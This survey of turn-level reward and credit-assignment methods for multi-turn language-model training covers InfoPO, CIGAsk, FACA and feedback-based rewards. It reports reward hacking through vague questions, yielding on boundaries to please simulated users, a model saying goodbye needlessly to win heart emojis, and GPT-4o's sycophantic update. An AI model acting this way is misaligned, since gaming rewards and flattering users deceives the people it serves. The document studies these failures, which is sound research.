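| Training | Cases passed, out of 30 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15.7 |
| GRPO, rewards summed over the conversation | 1.3 | 28.2 |
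| REINFORCE++, rewards summed over the conversation | 2.3 | 31.7 |
| REINFORCE++, a reward for each turn | 5.7 | 50.3 |
| MICA | 8.7 | 58.2 |

The two REINFORCE++ rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the algorithm receives the rewards separately or as one sum. Keeping the rewards separate added almost 19 points. Replacing the judge used in training with either of two others changed the number of passed cases by at most one. But language models played the users and judged the results throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that people would feel better supported.

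Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, found a similar advantage with a different division of credit. Their simulated user reports a mood and a willingness to engage after each reply, and the final state determines the outcome. Each turn's advantage is

$$A_k = A + \alpha\,(p_k - \bar p),$$

where $A$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the conversation, $p_k$ is the improvement during turn $k$ and $\bar p$ is the average improvement per turn. The corrections add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's total.

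This can reward a helpful turn even when the conversation as a whole did worse than others in its group. Suppose that $A = -0.5$ and the turns brought improvements of 0.06, 0 and −0.03. With $\alpha = 15$, as in the experiments, the advantages are 0.25, −0.65 and −1.10, so training would reinforce the first turn.

On a scale from −100 to 100, Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training on the outcome alone and +22.4 after training with the corrected advantages. Training without subtracting the average raised its score to only +10.0. The fully trained model still scored +16.6 when a different language model simulated the user.

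These outcomes measure an effect on the hearer, which isn't always what a good reply should maximise. In some *EIBench* scenarios, the user presses the model to abandon a boundary. All 15 models in the main comparison left this user in a worse state, and the trained Qwen3-8B reached only +0.2. The score counts mood and the relationship but has no separate term for keeping the boundary. If the simulated user calms down when they get their way, a model can raise its score by giving in.

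### The scorer's hidden knowledge

All these methods depend on a scorer with information that the policy lacks. ITPO's judges have the correct solution, the target article or the diagnosis. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4o has the character's private goal, and the simulators for emotional support keep a record of the user's state. Dividing the outcome among the turns doesn't reduce this dependence. If the scorer has the wrong goal, the division spreads the error over the turns that seemed to serve that goal.

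Even when the goal is known, the reward also reflects the designer's opinions. The medical judge in ITPO gives 8 to 10 points for a correct diagnosis with exactly the right advice, but only 1 or 2 if the advice also includes general tips on diet or sleep. Declining to diagnose earns 0, the same as a wrong diagnosis, so a model that is still unsure after its last question does better by guessing. RLVR creates the same incentive when requests are incomplete.

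With real users, the designer usually has no record of the goal. A user who closes the chat after an answer may have found what they needed or given up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit for emotional support, where their method needs feedback on every turn, and that feedback is hard to get outside a simulation.

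## Rewarding questions for the information they bring (InfoPO and CIGAsk)

Under the normalised version of ITPO, a good question earns nothing if the conversation later fails. Rewarding the question for what the user's reply changes avoids this. If the reply makes the right booking more likely, the question earns credit even if the model then enters the wrong date. A question whose answer changes nothing earns nothing, whereas ICPO gives a full point to almost any model response that doesn't attempt an answer.

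InfoPO, a method from 2026, measures how much the user's reply changes what the model does next. CIGAsk, also from 2026, measures how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

### How much a reply changes the next action

In InfoPO, which Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *InfoPO*, the model first finishes a conversation with a simulated user. Suppose it asked $a_t$, the user replied $u_{t+1}$, and the model's next action consisted of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$. The model then computes the probability of those same tokens twice, once with the user's reply in the history and once with the phrase "No information found" ($\varnothing$) in its place. The question's reward is the average difference per token:

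$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\bigl[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, a_t, u_{t+1}, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, a_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\bigr].$$

If the user answers "Four" and the model books a table for four, the reward is large, because the model would seldom have chosen four without the reply. The reward is close to zero when the model does what it would have done anyway. The method needs no extra conversations, but the second calculation makes training take about 1.6 times as long.

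Kong and colleagues also prove that a model can't succeed reliably without information of this kind. If the user has one of $M$ equally likely goals and the model must identify it with an error rate of at most $\delta$, the total information reward has to average at least

$$\log M - h(\delta) - \delta\log(M-1),$$

where $h(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$. For four goals and a 10% error rate, this is about 0.95. The theorem concerns an idealised reward that compares the actual reply with an average over possible replies instead of a fixed phrase. It also gives only a necessary condition, since a model can take in plenty of information and still act on it badly.

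Training therefore combines the information reward with the task outcome. InfoPO computes a GRPO-style advantage for each and adds them:

$$A = A^{\text{outcome}} + \beta\, g\, A^{\text{info}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the group, and $\beta$ and $T$ are constants. When every conversation in a group has the same outcome, $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is zero and the gate $g$ is at its maximum of 0.5, so the model can still learn which questions were informative. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, between 31% and 76% of groups had identical outcomes early in training, depending on the benchmark.

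As outcomes begin to differ, the gate reduces the weight on information by an amount that depends on $T$. A group split evenly between outcomes of 0 and 1 still has a gate of about 0.27 with $T = 0.5$, the value for two of the three benchmarks, but its gate is close to 0 with $T = 0.05$, the value for τ²-Bench.

The benchmarks were UserGym, ColBench and τ²-Bench. UserGym is a set of eight small environments, such as travel planning and guessing games. In ColBench, a simulated user gradually explains what a Python function should do. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over the parts of UserGym and τ²-Bench. UserRL, Search-R1 and RAGEN are earlier reinforcement learning methods.

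| Training | UserGym, score | ColBench, tests passed | ColBench, tasks solved | τ²-Bench, success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.34 | 24.2% | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| UserRL | 0.50 | 43.6% | 32.7% | 12.7% |
| Search-R1 | 0.49 | 45.7% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| RAGEN | 0.50 | 44.9% | 34.8% | 16.7% |
| InfoPO | 0.55 | 53.4% | 42.6% | 17.7% |

InfoPO helped most on ColBench, where the model can't write the function without learning what the user has left out. On τ²-Bench it was only one point ahead of RAGEN. The abstract reports a 14% to 16% advantage over GRPO-based methods, but the average gain over RAGEN, the strongest of them for this model, is 11%.

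The information reward helped little without a reward for the task outcome. A version trained on the information reward alone averaged 0.31 across all the scores, compared with 0.27 before training and 0.46 for the full method. A version with both rewards but no gate averaged 0.40, slightly below RAGEN's 0.41, so InfoPO's lead over RAGEN depends on the gate.

### Earning the reward with a vague question

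A model can exploit the information reward by asking vague questions. "Could you tell me more?" can draw a long answer from the user, and a long answer is likely to change what the model writes next, even if it contains nothing the task requires.

Kong and colleagues checked for this by comparing targeted questions, which asked for a specific detail the task needed (such as an order number), with generic, broad openers. They also compared pairs of turns with responses of similar length, to make sure that length didn't explain the difference.

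| | InfoPO | InfoPO without the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted questions among the best-rewarded 10% of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the best-rewarded 10% of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Targeted minus generic, similar length | 0.319 | −0.055 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

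With the gate, targeted questions earned clearly more than generic ones of similar length, though a generic question still earned more than half as much as a targeted one. Without the gate, targeted questions earned slightly less than generic ones, and conversations grew longer. The information reward uses the same formula in both columns, so the formula alone doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking. The task outcome must also have enough weight.

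Another defence is to change the simulated user. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained with a strict user who reveals a detail only when asked a specific, relevant question. Vague questions then receive little reward, but only because the simulated user is unhelpful. A real person might answer "Could you tell me more?" by explaining everything, which would make it a good question.

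### Whether the reply points to the right answer

InfoPO rewards any change in the model's next action, including a change for the worse. CIGAsk, which Li, Wu and Meng (2026) presented in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, uses the correct answer $y^*$ as its yardstick. Each clarifying question earns the log-ratio

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, a_t, u_{t+1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t, a_t, \varnothing)}.$$

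$P_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a reference model that is frozen during training. The researchers limit the ratio to between −0.5 and 2 so one extreme value can't dominate.

In one test question, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. The user means 2019, and the answer is 73,260. When a model that had only been prompted asked "Could you provide more context?", the user repeated the request, and the model answered 131,028. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

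To see how much reward such questions bring, suppose that without a reply the model gives the 2019 and 2018 figures a probability of 30% each. These probabilities and the others below are invented, and the last column treats each figure as a single token.

| Question and reply | Probability of the right answer | CIGAsk's log-ratio | InfoPO's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Which period?" – "December 31, 2019" | 30% → 90% | $\log 3 = 1.10$ | 1.10 for answering with the 2019 figure |
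| "More context?" – the user repeats the request | 30% → 30% | $\log 1 = 0$ | 0 |
| "Which period?" – the user says 2018 by mistake | 30% → 5% | $\log\tfrac{1}{6} = -1.79$, limited to −0.5 | 1.10 for answering with the 2018 figure |

Both methods reward the useful question and give no reward for the useless one. They differ when the user replies with the wrong figure by mistake and the model becomes confident in it. InfoPO still rewards the question and has to rely on the task outcome to correct the model, while CIGAsk penalises a sensible question for the user's error.

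The logarithm measures relative change, so a question that raises the probability from 1% to 2% earns 0.69, the same as one that raises it from 50% to 100%, even though the first question would hardly ever lead to a correct answer by itself.

### When to ask and how to ask

The log-ratio can't teach a model that never asks, because there is no question to score. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus that depends on whether human annotators labelled the request as ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for answering one without asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets no bonus for answering one directly. This bonus does reward the act of asking itself, and like ICPO it requires knowing in advance which requests are incomplete.

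CIGAsk computes two kinds of advantage and adds them together. For the first, it adds the bonus to the final answer's score, compares the total with those of the other conversations in the group, and applies the result to every token, as GRPO does. For the second, it compares each question's log-ratio only with those of other questions in the group, and applies the result only to the tokens where the model asked that question.

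Because of the separate normalisation, a question's information advantage depends on the other questions in its group. If a group contains only two questions, with log-ratios of 1.10 and 0.10, their information advantages are +1 and −1, so training discourages the second question even though its reply helped slightly. The method excludes log-ratios of exactly 0 from the comparison, so the useless question in the table would get no information advantage, positive or negative. If all the questions in a group are equally informative, none gets an information advantage.

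The main test used PACIFIC, a collection of questions about financial reports. About 16% of the questions are ambiguous. GPT-4o simulated the user. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B measure the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Reward | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Outcome and log-ratio | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
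| Outcome and bonus | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| All three (CIGAsk) | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The full reward beat outcome-only training by 11 points. Most of the increase in asking came from the bonus. With the log-ratio but no bonus, the model still answered five out of six ambiguous requests without asking. The log-ratio seems to have made the questions more useful, particularly for a model with 3 billion parameters. Without the log-ratio, that model asked about as often, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

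CIGAsk asked for clarification on 26% of clear requests, which adds up to many unnecessary questions because most requests are clear. If 16% of the test set is ambiguous, as in the whole collection, about three in five of the model's questions were unnecessary. A version built on Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. On two sets of trivia questions, the Qwen model asked for clarification only 5.6% and 9.4% of the time.

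### Which model should do the scoring

InfoPO uses the model under training to score its own questions. Li and colleagues object that the same question and reply can then receive different rewards as the model changes. The model could also raise the ratio by getting worse at answering without the reply, rather than by asking better questions. A frozen model gives the same exchange the same score throughout training.

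CIGAsk tested this by letting the current model do the scoring. The answer score fell from 79.5 to 60.7, and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Leaving out the log-ratio gave a better score of 74.4. However, each result comes from a single training run.

The drift evidently doesn't always ruin training, since InfoPO works despite it. Deng and colleagues also score with the current model, because they want the reward to reflect that model's remaining uncertainty. They trained a small model that only decides whether to interrupt another model with a question for the user. Its reward is the change in the probability of the user's written goal, so staying silent earns 0 and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. They compared it with a version rewarded by a model that judged question quality, using 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

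| Model that asks the questions | Task success | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained with a judge of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained with information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Rewarding information gain led to fewer questions and better results, though the evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. The two trained versions did equally well on the shop tasks, so the whole difference in success comes from the 50 airline tasks.

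Another result suggests the success rates are very noisy. When the researchers rewarded the probability of the goal after the reply, without subtracting the probability before it, success fell five points to 12.8%. But the earlier probability is the same for every question in a group, so by the published formulas subtracting it shouldn't change the advantages. Either much of that drop was chance, or the two versions differed in some other way.

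### Judging the question itself

A judge has the practical advantage of being able to score a question's quality without requiring the correct answer or the user's goal. In *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025), the model earns up to one point for the correct format and another if a judge rates its clarifying question as relevant, specific and clear. The researchers created 25,000 training conversations with ambiguous requests from MultiWOZ.

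Although the reward didn't measure success, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate in simulated bookings rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Most of the benefit may come from the training data, because DPO on conversations with and without the clarifying questions reached 45.7%, which is within the margin of error of 46.2%.

The judge sees the question but not what the user's reply contributes, so a well-phrased question about an irrelevant detail could earn the point. The judge always gives 0 to a model that rightly asks nothing. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions and could encourage them in other settings.

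Liao, Liao and Zhao (2026), in *Prism*, look at the final output instead. If a user wants help planning a holiday, the word "Okinawa" matters more than the words around it. Prism estimates each word's importance from how strongly it affects a second model's judgment of whether the text contradicts itself. It then multiplies this importance by the probability the model gave the word:

$$R^* = \sum_i (\text{importance of word } i)\times P(\text{word } i \mid \text{request, clarification, preceding words}).$$

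A clarification scores well if the model writes the important words with high confidence, on average over simulated continuations. The score doesn't require a correct answer to compare against, but it also doesn't measure whether the model is right. High confidence that the user wants Okinawa earns the same reward even if the user wants Osaka.

Prism uses this reward to choose examples for imitation and DPO. It also has the model ask questions in a logical order, for example about the destination before the activities. On complex requests, 11.5% of its questions were out of order, compared with 30% for CollabLLM on the same base model.

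### The user's time and attention

Liao and colleagues are unusual in measuring the user's effort directly. In a study with 20 people, tasks took 22.3% less time with Prism than with CollabLLM. Recordings of brain activity also suggested a lower mental load with Prism, but participants seem to have used it before the other systems, so growing fatigue could explain that result. Prism also presents several questions at once in a table with suggested answers, which probably saves time regardless of the reward.

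The information rewards don't include the user's time. Raising the probability of the right answer from 90% to 95% earns about 0.05, however long the user needs to reply. The simplest remedy is an explicit penalty for the user's effort. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) deducts 0.1 for a question that takes the user moderate effort to answer and 0.5 for one that takes a lot, and adds 0.05 for good interactions. Without these terms, the model asked 4.65 questions on average, and only about half of them were good. The researchers chose the amounts by trial and error, so the amounts don't measure how much a question burdens a user.

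Whether the user can answer a question matters too. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model for software tasks that was rewarded for asking relevant questions that a user could realistically answer. It matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Simply training with users who lose patience seems less effective. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), this gave no clear advantage even when the test users were also impatient.

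Questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants made everyday decisions with an assistant that either answered immediately or asked two questions first. Some answers contained a planted mistake. For example, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then give an answer that respected that preference but missed the deadline.

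Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers they received and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered. Their answers were also better tailored to their preferences, so the questions alone may not have caused these differences. Still, a reward based only on information gained or user satisfaction would not account for the reduced checking and missed mistakes.

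### When a guess is better

Asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Suppose that a guess is right with probability $p$, that correcting a wrong one costs the user $k$ minutes, and that answering a question takes $c$ minutes and always settles the matter. The model should ask if

$$(1-p)\,k > c.$$

Let $p$ be 0.7 and $c$ be 0.2. If the user wants a soup recipe and the model guesses the number of servings, a wrong guess might take half a minute to correct. The expected delay is 0.15 minutes, which is less than $c$, so guessing is better. If the model is buying a plane ticket and guesses the date, a wrong guess might take an hour to correct. The expected delay is then 18 minutes, so asking is better. The log-ratio for asking is the same in both cases, $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$, because it depends only on the probabilities.

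CIGAsk's bonus discourages guessing more than InfoPO's does. A correct guess about a request labelled ambiguous still loses 0.3 under CIGAsk, while InfoPO gives it the full task outcome. CollabLLM's reward comes closer to the right comparison, because it simulates the user's correction and penalizes the extra text. But it penalizes text about soup as much as text about a plane ticket. A reward that weighted mistakes by how serious they are would need an estimate of $k$ for each request, and neither the correct answer nor the user's reply to a clarifying question provides one.

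## Treating the user's next turn as evidence (FACA)

A user's next message often shows how well the previous reply worked. If an assistant proposes a table for two and the user writes "No, there are four of us", the proposal was wrong, and the designer can learn this without simulating further conversations. Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), a method from August 2026, turns such reactions into turn-level rewards. It classifies the user's next turn, for example as confirming or objecting, and credits or blames the agent for everything it did since the user's previous message.

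Yiwen Zhao and colleagues present FACA in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*. Their agents serve customers using software tools, so an agent may send several messages and make several tool calls before the user replies. FACA treats these messages and calls as one segment.

### From a reaction to an advantage

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays the user and labels each message it writes by what the message does. The agent sees only the message, and FACA converts the label into a score. The last column shows how often each label occurred in one training run.

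| What the user does | Score | Share of reactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms a proposal | +1 | 31.9% |
| Closes the conversation | +1 | 8.1% |
| Reveals a requested piece of information | +1 | 36.5% |
| Stays vague | 0 | 12.4% |
| (Invalid label) | 0 | 2.1% |
| Asks for clarification | −1 | 4.2% |
| Challenges a proposal | −1 | 2.8% |
| Changes their mind | −1 | 2.0% |

These labels are dialogue acts, much like those in the older booking systems. FACA uses them only to compute the reward, so the agent still has to interpret the message on its own. The labels describe the user's acts, whereas ICPO's judge labels the model's.

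The reward has two parts. The first is the ordinary GRPO advantage of conversation $k$, $A^{\text{outcome}}_k$, which depends on whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. For the second, FACA takes the score $f_{k,q}$ of the user's reaction to segment $q$ and compares it with the reactions at the same point in the group's other conversations:

$$ A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q} = \frac{f_{k,q} - \operatorname{mean}(f_q)}{\operatorname{std}(f_q)}.$$

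Every token the agent wrote in the segment then receives

$$A_{k,q} = A^{\text{outcome}}_k + \lambda A^{\text{reaction}}_{k,q}, \qquad \lambda \le 0.5.$$

Suppose that four conversations all fail, so that every outcome advantage is zero. The reactions to the first segment may still differ:

| User's reaction | Score | Reaction advantage | After weighting by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confirms | +1 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
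| Reveals a requested detail | +1 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Challenges | −1 | −1.51 | −0.75 |
| Stays vague | 0 | −0.30 | −0.15 |

The scores have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.83. The vague reaction gets a negative advantage because its score is below the group's mean. In training, all conversations had the same outcome in 39% of groups for the smaller agent and 31% for the larger, though in many of these groups every conversation succeeded.

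The limit of 0.5 keeps the outcome dominant on average. Reactions made up about 36% of the total size of the advantages for the smaller agent and 34% for the larger. But a single reaction can still outweigh the outcome. Suppose four of the eight conversations in a group succeed, and in one of those four the user objects at a point where the other seven users confirm. The outcome advantage is +1, but the weighted reaction advantage is about −1.32, so training discourages that segment, even if the user was objecting to a correct refusal.

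### A gain concentrated in Telecom

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with FACA and, separately, with the outcome alone. They kept the starting model, simulated user and training data the same, and ran each setup three times. Training used only airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved across nine customer-service domains from three versions of that benchmark.

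| Domain | 8B, outcome only | 8B, FACA | 14B, outcome only | 14B, FACA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ Airline | 28.0 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 38.0 |
| τ Retail | 52.2 | 43.8 | 58.3 | 56.5 |
| τ² Airline | 32.0 | 38.0 | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| τ² Retail | 46.5 | 54.4 | 69.0 | 62.3 |
| τ² Telecom | 30.7 | 41.2 | 26.3 | 83.6 |
| τ³ Airline | 39.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| τ³ Retail | 50.0 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
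| τ³ Telecom | 29.8 | 53.5 | 50.6 | 82.7 |
| τ³ Banking | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| Average | 34.7 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 52.7 |

FACA had the higher average in all three pairs of runs at each size, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But it comes largely from the two Telecom domains. Without them, the average gain would be 2.7 points at 8B and only 0.4 at 14B. FACA did worse in one of the three Retail domains at 8B and in two at 14B.

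The paper's explanation is that Telecom users have to change settings on their own phones and say what happened, so their next message shows whether an instruction worked. In a retail task, the agent may change an order incorrectly without the user noticing.

In one pair of 14B runs, much of the improvement seems to come from leaving the user to do what only the user can do. Both agents sometimes tried to operate the user's phone directly, which the test rejects as an error. In one task, the FACA agent made this mistake twice and then guided the user through the changes, while the other agent made it five times and reached the error limit. The other agent reached that limit in 68 of the 73 τ² Telecom conversations where only the FACA agent succeeded, so the improvement might be smaller in a test that tolerated more errors.

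The reactions themselves appear to matter. In single runs at 8B, Zhao and colleagues attached each reaction to a neighbouring segment or randomised the scores.

| Reaction score | Weight $\lambda$ | Nine domains | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct segment | 0.5 | 39.4 | 47.4 |
| Correct segment | 0.1 | 36.8 | 45.6 |
| None (outcome only) | 0 | 34.7 | 30.3 |
| Neighbouring segment | 0.5 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
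| Random | 0.5 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| Correct segment, sign reversed | −0.5 | 15.1 | 17.1 |

Either change erased the gain, so giving different turns different amounts of credit wasn't enough. A weight of 0.1 produced most of the Telecom improvement, which suggests a developer could keep the reactions' influence small there.

The agents also did somewhat better in two unfamiliar settings without further training. On Pare-Bench, where an agent watches activity on a phone and offers help, FACA raised the number of completed scenarios from 9 to 15 out of 143 with the 8B model, and from 15 to 19 with the 14B model. On Co-Gym, where agent and user share a workspace, FACA scored higher in 13 of 16 comparisons, though it delivered slightly fewer travel plans. These results come from one run per agent.

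### What the labels assume

Real users don't label their messages. The labels in this experiment also reflect more knowledge than a reader's guesses would, because the simulated user's prompt defines confirming as agreeing with the right action and challenging as pushing back on a wrong proposal. A real customer may agree to the wrong flight, but the simulator has the customer's full instructions, so its labels bring some knowledge of the hidden goal into the reward.

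FACA can also score the agent unfairly because it penalizes the agent whenever the user changes their mind, even if the reason is that two guests have cancelled and the user needs a smaller table. This did little harm in the experiment because the simulator was instructed to make such changes rarely, but it would probably do more harm with real users.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that giving credit for eliciting information can reward unnecessary questions. Asking for one more detail is a fairly safe way to earn +1. The agents showed no clear sign of exploiting this, since the share of reactions that revealed a requested detail stayed at about 36% throughout training, while confirmations rose from 26% to 37%.

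### Reactions in real conversations

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines how well real messages could serve the same purpose. It uses two large collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Many LMSYS users were comparing chatbots, while WildChat is closer to everyday use.

The researchers labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. The six labels were praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback, in which the user rephrases the request, points out an error, corrects it or asks for more information. Negative feedback was frequent, especially later in conversations, and praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini chose the right label for only 49% of messages and found just 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Newer models would probably do better, but even the human annotators didn't always agree on the labels.

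Praise can be misleading even when it is correctly identified. User messages whose answers received praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users congratulated the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Training a policy on this praise teaches it to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues then trained two older open models on WildChat conversations. One method, KTO, makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the other methods, the models learned to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from either the user's original message alone or that message and the later complaint. MT-Bench contains short questions, while WildBench contains longer, more detailed requests.

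| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and criticism | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to messages that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

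Using the user's complaint helped on short questions but hurt on detailed ones. Most of the benefit elsewhere came from imitating a better model, since new answers to random messages did best on WildBench.

The researchers suggest that learning to infer unspoken wishes makes a model follow explicit instructions less closely. The training data also teach the model to produce details it had no way of knowing the user wanted. If a user asks for a plot and later writes "Could you label the y-axis?", the new answer includes the label even though the original message didn't mention it. The models that imitated an all-knowing oracle in the flight experiments had a similar problem.

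### Learning from the message without a label

A follow-up message contains more than approval or disapproval, and a language model can use the rest without classifying it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model's reply was originally with how likely it would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message. For the token $y_i$ of the reply, the advantage is

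$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid h_t, u_{t+1}, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid h_t, y_{<i})}.$$

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. When the complaint is included in its context, the model is less likely to add "water is wet" after "YES", so training discourages those extra words in particular. FACA would have given the whole segment the same negative score.

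They trained on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures, for instance from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on instruction following. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. Real follow-up messages can therefore be useful despite their noise, though most gains were modest.

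When a request is incomplete, training with this formula probably discourages useful clarifying questions. Suppose the model asks "For how many people?" and the user answers "Four." A model that already knew the answer would have no reason to ask, so the question probably becomes less likely in hindsight. The benchmarks that Kleine Buening and colleagues used don't test for this, because they score answers rather than the decision to ask.

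A complaint also doesn't show which part of a system failed. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that looks up a user's stored preferences before it replies. They score the user's next message with keywords, such as "redo" for dissatisfaction and "thanks" for satisfaction, and reduce the score if the user has changed the subject. If a user complains even though the assistant retrieved a relevant preference, the method assumes the lookup was probably not at fault and updates it only slightly. In tests with simulated users, the system's record of each user became badly distorted without this rule.

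### What silence means

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) notes that many first requests receive no follow-up. For these, it uses a reward model that predicts what a user would like based on their earlier conversations.

Treating silence as disapproval would be a mistake, as Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026). They use copying an answer as their example of a reaction. A copy requires both that the user likes the answer and that they are inclined to copy it. Some useful answers are seldom worth copying, as in this invented example:

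| | Factual answer | Conversational reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who copy it | 50% | 5% |
| All users who copy it | 40% | 4% |
| Satisfied users among those who don't copy it | 67% | 79% |

A reward model that counted every uncopied answer as a failure would rate the factual answer ten times as highly as the other one, although users liked both equally. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the probability that the user likes each answer and the probability that a user in this situation would react. An uncopied answer then counts partly as a success and partly as a failure.

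They prove that this correction removes the bias if the estimated probabilities are right. Estimating them is difficult because the data show only the product of two rates, the share of users who are satisfied and the share of satisfied users who react. A copying rate of 4% could mean that 80% of users are satisfied and 5% of those copy, or that 8% are satisfied and half of those copy. The experiments used datasets with known ratings and simulated which users would react, so they don't show how well the method separates these cases in real use.

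### A recognised intention and a pleased reaction

FACA scores "No, I meant the 12th" and "Perfect, thanks!" on the same scale, but they are evidence of different things. The first helps establish what the user was asking for, while the second shows that the user is pleased, which in Austin's terms is an effect on the hearer. Even a perfect record of users' reactions therefore wouldn't settle whether the model had served their intentions.

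A reward for recognising the user's intention and a reward for the user's immediate reaction usually agree when the user can judge the reply. They differ if the assistant says "Your table is booked" when the booking has failed, because the user thanks it although the request remains unfulfilled. They can also differ when an assistant correctly explains that a ticket is non-refundable, since it may have understood the request perfectly and still annoy the customer. In both cases, the first reward would favour the honest reply, while the second would favour whatever the user wants to hear.

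### What models learn from pleased users

Meta tested a reward of the second kind on a large scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a combination of this prediction, helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions by testing them on real users.

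| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The model achieved it mainly by sounding more cheerful. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the version with the highest weight began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. This is clearly reward hacking, because the model recreated the situations in which people give hearts without improving its answers. The reward model also tended to penalise valid refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

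An April 2025 update to GPT-4o caused a more serious problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept such behaviour in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

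Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial with users couldn't expose the problem because it measured much the same reaction that training had encouraged.

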